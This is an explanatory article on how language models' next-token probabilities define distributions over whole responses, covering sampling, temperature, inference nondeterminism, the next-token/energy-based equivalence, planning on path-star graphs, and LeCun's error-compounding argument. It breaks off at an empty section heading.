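# What next-token probabilities show about a language model's behaviour and reasoning

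## How does a next-token distribution become a distribution over whole responses?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for each piece of text that could come next, the probability that it does. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are very large neural networks that write by computing these probabilities, picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Researchers use the probabilities to estimate which answer a model will give and how far to trust it, what sort of character its text expresses, and how often it will do something its makers did not want. Some also use them to argue about whether a model reasons. All of these uses depend on what the probabilities are, and on how a probability for the next piece of text turns into a probability for a whole reply.

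### Tokens, logits and softmax

A token is a piece of text from the model's vocabulary, a list that developers fix before training. It is often a word or part of a word. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Different models split a word like "strawberry" in different places. Older models were notorious for miscounting its r's because the network receives tokens rather than letters.

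The context is all the text the model has to go on when it computes the next token: the user's prompt, any instructions that come before it, and whatever part of the response already exists. From the context the network computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function with the name softmax turns them into a probability distribution, that is, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

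p(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the vertical bar means "given". *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-service agent with four tokens in its vocabulary: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, and deny the request. Their logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum gives a next-token distribution of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Only the differences between logits affect the distribution, so adding 10 to all four would not change it.

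### From one token to a whole response

Write x for the prompt and y for a response made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole response as a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that the network gives to one token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, and "Darwin" 0.9 after "Charles". The response then begins "Charles Darwin" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability that it stops there also depends on a special end token in the vocabulary. If the model gives that token 0.95 after "Darwin", the complete response has probability 0.72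 × 0.95 = 0.684. Because of the end token, short and long responses belong to a single distribution, called the response distribution, whose probabilities sum to 1 if generation is certain to stop eventually.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Running the response through the network gives these probabilities. In practice, programs add their logarithms, because the products quickly become tiny. The full distribution is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal calculate. But a program can sample from it by picking the first token at random according to its probability, appending it to the context, and repeating this with each new next-token distribution until it picks the end token. This procedure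 produces each response with exactly the probability given by the product, so each complete run is one draw from the response distribution.

In the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Claude Shannon described text as the output of a random source that emits symbols one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. He also produced sample sentences from such sources by hand, using the frequencies of letters and words in English.

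The chain rule is exact, so any distribution over sequences of tokens can be factorised into next-token distributions. This makes two definitions of a language model in the literature compatible. Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones, while Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, starts from a distribution over whole sequences and derives the next-token form.

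Once whole responses have probabilities, we can add them up to get the probability of a group of responses. For example, the probability that a response names Darwin is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that do, whatever their wording. Summing over all values of a variable we don't care about, here the wording, is called marginalising. The variable is often a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a probabilistic model adds to explain what is observed. If an unsigned note came from one of two colleagues, the writer is a latent variable. Suppose the writer is Ann with probability 0.7 and Ben with probability 0.3, and that Ann ends half her notes with "cheers" and Ben a tenth of his. Marginalising over the writer gives "cheers" a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Models of written reasoning and of a chatbot's character have the same form, with a chain of reasoning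 or a persona as the latent variable.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers first train a network on a very large amount of existing text, mostly from the web. At each position, the network computes its next-token distribution. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that comes next in the text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to lower the average loss.

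During training, the context at each position is the real text up to that point, whatever the model would have picked. This practice, called teacher forcing, means that the model always continues text from the corpus in training, whereas in use it continues text that is partly its own.

Minimising the loss pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so the model learns more than which token is most likely. If a context continues with A in 60% of cases and with B in the other 40%, a model that gives A the probability q and B the probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is lowest, at 0.67, when q equals 0.6, and rises to 0.98 when q is 0.9. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses at all positions of a document add up to minus the logarithm of the document's probability under the chain rule. Training on one token at a time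 therefore fits a distribution over whole documents.

A network with only this training is a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with a second question, as if both were on an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers the question. Part of post-training uses the same cross-entropy loss on example responses. Another part raises the probability of responses that earn a high score, and after that the model's probabilities are no longer estimates of how often a token comes next in some body of text.

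### The likeliest token and the likeliest response

Suppose the first token of a response is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations, and B has only one. By the chain rule, the two responses that start with A each have probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the one that starts with B has probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

The simplest way to pick tokens is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely one. In this example, it picks A and then, after breaking a tie, produces a response with probability 0.3. It misses the most likely response, which starts with B, because it chooses the first token without accounting for how A's probability of 0.6 is split between two responses. Finding the most likely response in general would require searching through many partial responses. Machine translation systems do a limited version of this, called beam search,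 but chatbots generally do not.

"The model's most likely answer" can therefore mean several things. If the two responses that start with A are different phrasings of "Paris" and B leads to "Lyon", the most likely answer is Paris, with a total probability of 0.6 across both phrasings, even though the most likely single string is the one for Lyon. A researcher who reports the model's answer under greedy decoding has not directly measured either the most likely answer or the most likely string.

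According to Jurafsky and Martin, pure greedy decoding produces generic and repetitive text, while pure sampling picks odd tokens from the tail of the distribution often enough to spoil sentences, even though each one is improbable. Practical samplers fall between the two. The most common adjustment is temperature, a number T by which the sampler divides all logits before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the top token's probability is 0.637 at temperature 1, 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and 0.453 at temperature 2. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually decodes greedily at that setting.

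Temperature acts on one token at a time, which can give a different result from applying it to whole responses. At temperature 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities of A and B to get 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling gives B 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the whole responses, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, would instead give B 0.16/0.34, or about 0.47.

| Response | Network's probability | Temperature 0.5 at each token | Whole responses squared and rescaled |
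|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| A, second continuation | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.471 |

Both procedures sharpen the distribution, but sharpening token by token lowers the probability of B, while sharpening over whole responses raises it. The gap grows with more sharpening. With the fourth power instead of the square, B has probability 0.16 token by token and 0.61 over whole responses, and in the limit the first method always produces A and the second always produces B. Lowering the temperature is therefore not the same as favouring the responses that the network makes most likely overall. That requires different algorithms, some of which are now used on written reasoning.

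Truncation is a cruder method that removes unlikely tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. Top-p sampling, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when the distribution is flat and fewer when it is peaked. With p at 0.8, the customer-service agent keeps its two most likely tokens, whose probabilities become 0.76 and 0.24 after rescaling. In the A and B example, a threshold of 0.55 removes B at the first step because A alone reaches it, so the most likely of the three responses, which starts with B, can no longer occur.

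The blog post *What does a language model model?* explains in a footnote that a next-token network alone does not define a distribution over future sequences. The sampling loop around the network defines that distribution, so changing the loop changes the distribution. When someone quotes the probability of a response, it makes sense to ask whether it was computed under the network's own distribution (temperature 1, no truncation) or the sampler's.

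### What a served system returns

Most people use a model through a company's server, so the responses they get also depend on the company's choices. Providers usually put a system prompt, a text of standing instructions, before what the user typed. Jurafsky and Martin report that the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may also replace the model without notice while keeping its name, so a researcher who compares outputs from March and June may be comparing two networks.

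Even with all of this fixed, a model often doesn't return the same text every time at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

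The outputs vary because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He's team found that the order depends on how many other users' requests the server processes in the same batch. This number changes with traffic, and the batch size determines how the chip splits up its sums. The team rejected the common explanation that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the calculations in question give identical results when repeated on identical input. When the team rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses came out the same. The change made the process slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

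Such rounding differences are tiny and change greedy output only where two tokens nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token choices of a small Qwen model when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%, and each time the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. But a single changed token alters the context for every token after it. In experiments on school mathematics problems, the researchers trained models to keep their top two logits further apart. This reduced the share of responses with at least one differing token from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

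The same noise is present above temperature 0, but it is harder to notice because the text varies anyway. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities over repeated runs of four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. A probability from a single server call therefore has some measurement error, which is largest where the model's probability is split between tokens.

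The network is deterministic in that it returns the same distribution each time if its weights, context and arithmetic conditions are fixed. The sampler draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats exactly when restarted from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore call it imprecise to describe such models as inherently stochastic. Even with the same seed, though, the output can still change if the system prompt changes or the server gets busier.

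### Responses given prompts, and the prompts themselves

The response distribution p(y | x) gives the probability of a response y conditional on a prompt x. The joint probability of prompt and response is p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x), where p(x) is the probability of the prompt. The response distribution does not determine p(x), so two models can give every response the same probability after every prompt and still differ entirely on how probable the prompts are.

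The overall rate of any behaviour depends on both how the model responds to each prompt and how often each prompt occurs. Say a model gives harmful advice with probability 0.01 on one kind of prompt and 0.0001 on another. If the first kind makes up half of all prompts, the overall rate is about 1 in 200. If it makes up one in a thousand, the rate is about 1 in 9,000, even though the model's response distribution for each prompt is the same. The mix of prompts has to be estimated from other data, such as records of use.

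A base model can, in a sense, supply p(x). Its training covers every position in a document, so the chain rule, starting from the first token, gives a probability to any string, including one later used as a prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate how much each prompt token contributed to a response. The estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its probability when that token is unknown. The network does not output the second probability, so the paper calculates it by marginalising, which means summing the response's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by how probable each token is given the rest of the prompt. The weights come from applying Bayes' rule, which reverses the direction of a conditional probability, to the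 model's own next-token probabilities inside the prompt.

Here the network is used to model prompts, and how well it does this depends on its training. A base model estimates how often a string appears in documents like those it was trained on, which may be far from how often users type it. After post-training, its probabilities may no longer estimate even that. Developers who train on example conversations commonly compute the loss only on the response tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this with their instruction-following models to avoid penalising uncertainty about the prompt. The network still produces probabilities for the prompt tokens, but that stage of training does nothing to keep them in line with any real frequency.

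Logits may carry information that the probabilities do not. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) proposes a detector for false statements that treats a token's logit as a score for the whole sequence up to that token. If so, the logit should equal the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits at the following step, and a large drop from one to the other would suggest that the statement is false. *What does a language model model?* objects that next-token training determines only the conditional probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the logits at a given step leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the two quantities need not match. The post nonetheless accepts that the detector works, and speculates that training may happen to produce large logits after familiar contexts and small ones after bizarre ones, so that their size partly reflects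 how likely the context was. It leaves open whether this holds in any exact form, even for a model that has learned every next-token probability perfectly.

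## Does producing one token at a time mean looking only one token ahead?

A sampler adds one token at a time and never takes one back, and the training loss at each position scores only the next token. Critics of language models conclude that a model picks each token for how well it fits the text so far, without considering what comes later. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a one-step training signal biases models towards looking only a short way ahead, and that sampling at every step forces them to commit before they have compared alternatives. It gives the example of a 4 × 4 Sudoku, where every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The row and column of the first empty cell allow either 1 or 3, but a later cell can only be 3, which leaves 1 for the first. A solver that checks each entry only against the numbers already on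 the grid can't rule out 3 for the first cell.

The criticism confuses the order in which a model emits tokens with the information in its probabilities. A model that had learned the exact distribution of solved Sudokus would still emit one number at a time, but it would assign probability 1 to the digit 1 in the first cell, because no solution of this puzzle has a 3 there.

### What an exact next-token probability contains

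*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that any distribution over whole responses to a prompt can be expressed as next-token probabilities, provided responses have a maximum length and each has a non-zero probability. The probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that start with it. Dividing this by the probability of the same beginning without its last token gives the probability of that token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these next-token probabilities together, by the chain rule, recovers the original distribution. Each distribution over responses therefore corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and vice versa (a bijection).

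The correspondence becomes more informative when it is about scores. An energy-based model gives each whole response a score, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all possible responses. This is softmax again, applied to responses where a language model applies it to tokens. Blondel and colleagues split a response's score into a sum of contributions r(s, y), one for each token y in its context s. If only the finished response earns a score, the last token carries all of it and the earlier contributions are zero. A next-token model matches the energy-based model exactly if its logits are

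q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

where V(s) = ln Σ exp(q(s, y′)), with the sum running over every token y′ that could follow s. For the end token there is no future, so q equals r. For any other token, V contains the logits of the next step, these contain the V of the step after, and so on until the response ends. V(s) is thus the logarithm of a sum over all possible completions of s, each weighted by the exponential of its remaining score. In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, this relation is a case of the soft Bellman equation, and V is the soft value. "Soft" refers to the log-sum-exp function, which behaves like a smoothed maximum. For the numbers 5 and 1 it gives 5.02.

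For example, a prompt might have four equally likely valid responses, one beginning with the token A and three with B. Each valid response has a score of 0, and all others score so low that they add practically nothing to the sums, so V(A) = ln 1 = 0 and V(B) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Since r is 0 for both tokens, these values are also their logits, and softmax gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 and B a probability of 3/4. After B, each of the three continuations has probability 1/3, so all four valid responses have probability 1/4.

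A short-sighted model that used r alone would give A and B probability 1/2 each. The response that starts with A would then have probability 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. A third opening token, C, might fit the prompt as well as A or B but lead to no valid response. Its r would also be 0, but its V would be hugely negative, so its probability would be practically zero. The 3 in the first cell of the Sudoku is such a token.

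The equation also explains why lowering the temperature token by token differs from sharpening whole responses. At temperature 0.5, the sampler doubles every logit, which also doubles every V. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses would require a new V, the logarithm of a sum of squares, which the sampler cannot compute from the logits at the current step.

An exact next-token score therefore contains a sum over futures. Calculating that sum from the scores of whole responses takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with length, but training does not require this calculation because the frequencies in the data already reflect the sum. In a corpus with many copies of the four responses, three quarters of them start with B, so a model that minimises its loss on the first token will learn 3/4 without listing any continuations. Blondel and colleagues prove that teacher-forced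 next-token training and direct fitting of whole-response scores have the same lowest possible loss, and that the solution of one converts into a solution of the other. They checked this on artificial languages small enough to compute every sum. A network that received only earlier tokens and a network that scored complete sequences reached the same loss, and their loss curves were almost the same.

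In this notation, the quantity that Minut and colleagues use to detect false statements is r, which a model's next-token probabilities do not determine.

### From forecast to policy

Post-training by reinforcement learning works on whole responses from the start. A reward R(x, y) rates response y to prompt x, and it comes from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Rewards alone would push the network towards whatever strings happen to score best, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the network as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) over responses that the new model produces. Among all possible distributions, the one with the highest average reward minus penalty is

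p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Developers often multiply the penalty by a coefficient β, and R/β then takes the place of R.

Suppose the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 1/4, and one of the three that start with B gets a reward of 2 while the rest get 0. The exponential of 2 is 7.39, so the probability of the rewarded response rises to 7.39/(7.39 + 3), or 0.71, and the others fall to 0.096 each. The probability that the response begins with B rises from 0.75 to 0.90, so a reward that depends on the finished response changes the probability of the first token. If the response that starts with A had got the reward instead, the probability of B would have fallen to 0.29.

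The formula for the best distribution, p*, includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response that is impractical to compute. Without Z(x), sampling from p* requires slow, approximate methods, so developers instead train a next-token model until its response distribution comes close to p*. Blondel and colleagues show that maximising reward minus penalty over next-token models is the same problem as minimising the KL divergence between the model and p*. They describe this kind of post-training as distilling an energy-based model into a next-token model. The one-step signal in the first phase of training does not describe this phase, which fits the model's distribution over whole responses.

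The probabilities also change in meaning. Before post-training, the 0.75 for B was a forecast, which you could check by counting how often such texts continue with B. The 0.90 is part of a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Corpus frequencies cannot show a policy to be wrong, although one policy can earn more reward than another for the same penalty.

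Part of the forecast remains in the formula as the factor p_ref. Taking logarithms shows that, at the optimum, the change in a response's log-probability equals its reward minus ln Z(x), which is the same for all responses to the prompt. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at any finite reward. Real training stops short of the optimum, so these relations hold only approximately for a deployed chatbot. Still, a probability from such a model reflects both how text usually continues and what its developers rewarded, and we can't tell from the number alone how much comes from each.

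### What the equivalence leaves open

The proof covers arbitrary functions, treating q as a table with a separate entry for every context and token. A network instead has to compute its logits from a limited number of weights. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a next-token model must therefore both score the next token and estimate V, a sum over everything that might follow, from the text to the left. A network that scores whole responses can read each one to the end before scoring it. The paper does not establish how much harder q is to learn than R.

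Small errors in the logits have a limited effect on the distribution of whole responses. If no logit is off by more than ε and responses have at most T tokens, the KL divergence between the learned and the exact response distribution is at most 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.001, the limit is 2, which would still allow the model's typical responses to be about seven times likelier under its own distribution than under the exact one. This is a worst-case limit and doesn't show how errors build up in practice. A further result shows that some transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can get within any chosen ε, although its internal vectors must grow with the vocabulary. It doesn't show whether training will find that transformer.

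*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) comes closer to real networks, with a theorem about recurrent networks, which carry a working memory from one token to the next. The argument uses a small test program that reads a text and its next k tokens and flags some pattern, such as a faulty step in arithmetic. If the program flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, the next-token loss can be lowered by making flagged continuations less probable, and a slightly larger network can make that change. So if a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would hardly do better, no small test program can tell its k-token continuations from real ones by more than a chosen margin. In this sense, a loss on single tokens also penalises mistakes that show only over many tokens.

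The required network size grows polynomially with k, but the bound on running time grows exponentially or worse. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss, and experiments on path-finding suggest that this assumption can fail badly.

### Learning to find a path

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accepted that the chain rule lets a next-token model represent any distribution. They asked whether teacher forcing, which always shows the model the correct earlier tokens, leads it to learn the right one. They tested this on star-shaped graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt listed the graph's edges in random order, followed by the central node and a goal at the end of one path. The model had to list the nodes on the path from the centre to the goal, in order.

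Only the first step is difficult. The centre has d neighbours, one on each path, and nothing about them shows which one leads to the goal. The easy solution is to trace the path backwards from the goal. After the first step, the model only needs to look up the edge that leaves the current node.

The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch, the older pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape until it reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the path in about 1/d of cases, the rate expected from choosing the first step at random.

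Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to what they call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Because the model sees the correct previous node during training, it quickly learns to predict each later node by looking up the next edge, and those nodes then provide no further training signal. The model still has to learn the first node, which requires chaining several backward lookups, and it gets no training signal for a partly correct chain. Their follow-up tests support this account. When they supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node, the models nearly always followed its path to the end, whether or not the goal was there. When they reversed the target so that the response started at the goal, even models trained from scratch learned the task. They also tried hiding the correct response during training,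 so that the model had to predict every node from the prompt. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data.

The result is compatible with the equivalence. A model that guesses the first step among five paths has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on that token, while one that plans has a loss of 0, so the objective does favour planning. The failed models had removed this loss on the training graphs by memorising the first steps, so the training loss no longer favoured finding a general method. The equivalence, however, concerns the average loss over all graphs. Blondel and colleagues respond similarly, attributing the failure to the difficulty of reaching the minimum loss. Both sides agree that an exact next-token predictor would solve the task, but they disagree about how much this matters when ordinary training doesn't produce one.

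*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* recounts that the 2024 follow-up literature began from the proposal that this task was a counter-example to the idea that next-token prediction can learn anything. Later experiments overturned the strong version of that proposal. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) allowed next-token transformers up to 50 million fresh graphs, and the transformers learned the task. They also computed the loss on both the graph description and the path, which mattered a great deal.

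The number of examples these transformers needed rose steeply with the size of the graph, much faster than for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and can fill in tokens in any order. The diffusion models filled in the path from the goal back to the centre. In separate control experiments, Trainin and colleagues asked both types of model for only the first step, which removed this advantage, and reversed the path, which made the task easy for both. The two types then needed similar amounts of data. The transformers could still learn to look ahead, but generating the path from left to right meant they needed more data to do so.

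*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds a similar backward strategy in small transformers trained to predict two future tokens at once. So changing what a network is trained to predict can change the method it learns, even if it later generates output from left to right.

### How deep does the lookahead go?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps ahead a model can learn to look before it writes anything. They used the same star graphs but asked for only the first node. They define depth as the number of nodes on each branch beyond the centre. All graphs in a training run had the same depth, so a model could not learn on easier graphs first. They counted a model as capable at a given depth if it beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin for at least one of five branch counts, which is a generous standard.

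| Setting | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt and hidden reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned model, tested on graphs deeper than those it trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the backward search | 20, the greatest depth tried |

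Going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps to the search depth that models could learn. Larger models coped much better with many branches than with long ones. Models trained on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, yet models that had learned a shallower depth could still solve some graphs at those depths. The networks could therefore carry out a longer search than they could discover from feedback on the final answer alone.

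In an earlier study by Saparov and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss, small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard graphs learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything down. The ceiling of five to eight steps that Xu and colleagues found therefore comes from how their models were trained, not from a limit on what a transformer can compute. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its seven steps are a lower limit on what it might learn. Interpretability researchers have also found cases of planning inside trained language models.

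Writing out the search removed almost all of the difficulty. Models trained on written backward searches solved graphs of depth 20 after 20 training updates, because each written step requires only one lookup. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in a harder task, where a transformer with 28.5 million parameters had to find the route with the lowest total weight through a layered network. The model generalised to large graphs when it trained on examples with the intermediate steps written out, but not when it trained on about 340,000 examples without them.

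Alberghi and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the steps. The efficient one used dynamic programming, which finds the best route to every node in one layer before moving to the next. The other followed one route deep into the graph and backtracked whenever it found a better one, which made the text about 75% longer. With the same total number of training tokens, the model trained on the longer search did better on new graphs, although it had trained on fewer graphs. Padding the efficient search with repeated steps did not produce this gain. The model was also more confident of each next token in the longer search, and the researchers suggest that its small, regular steps are easier to learn. The best way for a next-token model to reach an answer may be the one that requires the least lookahead at each token, even if it takes more steps.

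Noci and colleagues tried to build lookahead into the network. At selected points, their model runs several extra steps on its internal vectors before it produces a token, and they trained those steps to match the tokens that follow. This raised accuracy on 9 × 9 Sudokus from 12.5% to 35.5%. A model with the same number of extra steps but without that training stayed at 12.5%, so the extra computing time alone was not enough.

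### When there is no single right answer

A path has one correct first node, but requests such as one for a new riddle have many good answers, and the writer has to settle on an idea before writing the first word. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces small tasks of this type. In one, a hidden graph links parents to their children. The model receives example triples, each listing two children and then their shared parent, and must produce new valid ones.

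The natural method is to choose a parent and then two of its children, but the parent comes last in the text. During training, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so the parent is easy to predict, and predicting it doesn't train the model to choose a parent first. The model has to learn directly which children are siblings. With m parents and n children each, there are m × n parent-child links but roughly m × n² sibling pairs. For 100 parents with 50 children each, that is 5,000 links and about 250,000 pairs.

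The researchers scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. They fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model either on next tokens alone or on a mixture that also included predicting the whole triple at once. The mixture raised the score nearly fivefold on this task and on a similar one about triangles in a graph. The models trained only on next tokens failed mostly by repeating training examples. In the triangle task, and in two others where the model had to list the edges of a circle or a line in scrambled order, no reordering of the tokens would have made next-token learning easy.

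Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as an inefficient use of data and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. A much smaller transformer gained little or nothing from the same change in training. The closest they came to a realistic task was summarising news. There, predicting several tokens at once made the outputs of larger models only slightly more varied.

The researchers also put a random, meaningless string in front of every training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. Even greedy decoding now produced varied and original outputs. In probabilistic terms, the plan is a latent variable, and an ordinary next-token distribution marginalises over all plans that are still possible. The researchers speculate that a random string lets the network fix one plan at the start and write from that, but they say they don't yet understand why it works.

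### Easy to sample, hard to factor

In all these tasks a short program could compute the exact next-token distribution, and the difficulty was in learning it. For some other distributions, the computation itself takes too long to be practical. One example is text that states a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can easily generate such text by picking two random primes and printing their product, followed by the primes. A next-token model has to produce the product first, and then factor it to give the right probabilities for the next digit. If the primes have several hundred digits each, no publicly known method can do that in a practical time on an ordinary computer. Cao and Vempala use this example to show a limit of the equivalence between next-token and whole-text generation when computing time is taken into account. The example doesn't contradict their own theorem,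 because the theorem allows so much running time.

The chain rule still holds here. After the product, the next-token distribution puts nearly all its probability on the correct digit, but the rule doesn't specify how much computation it takes to find that digit. If the text gave the primes first and the product last, each token would take little computation, since multiplication is easy. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) extends the example to any one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A text that gives the function's output and then its input is hard to produce from left to right but easy to produce from right to left.

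The ordinary program has an advantage because it remembers the primes while it prints the product. A language model that keeps only the prompt and the text so far cannot do this. Arnon and colleagues show that a memoryless generator can imitate one with k bits of private memory if it is roughly 2ᵏ times as large. For ten bits, it must be about a thousand times as large, but two large primes take thousands of bits, which makes imitation infeasible. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can avoid this problem by writing down the primes first, because its earlier text then serves as the memory. The researchers also consider models that can insert tokens anywhere, which could write the factors and then put the product in front. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that insertion is more powerful than generating tokens in any fixed order.

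Similar computational difficulties arise even when a model's next-token probabilities are easy to compute. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that finding the most probable response can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P and NP differ, keeping only the responses of an efficient next-token model that pass an easily checked test can leave a distribution that no efficient next-token model reproduces. The test could be, for example, whether the second half of a response solves a logic puzzle stated in the first half.

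In post-training, a reward of 0 for responses that pass a test and an extremely low one for all others makes p* almost exactly the reference model restricted to passing responses. Even if the reward and the reference model take little compute to run, and developers have a formula for the best distribution, there may be no efficient next-token model that matches it, in which case training can only bring the network closer.

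## Do small errors at each token make long responses unreliable?

Training brings a network close to the distribution its developers want, but not all the way, so at each step some probability goes to tokens that spoil the response. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even a tiny error rate must ruin long responses. In posts that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun writes e for the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. A response of n tokens is then correct with probability

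(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, this probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. It halves about every 693 tokens (ln 2 divided by e). LeCun accepted that training can lower e, but not that it can remove the problem. His remedy is to give up autoregressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it. He still called such models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

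### What the formula assumes

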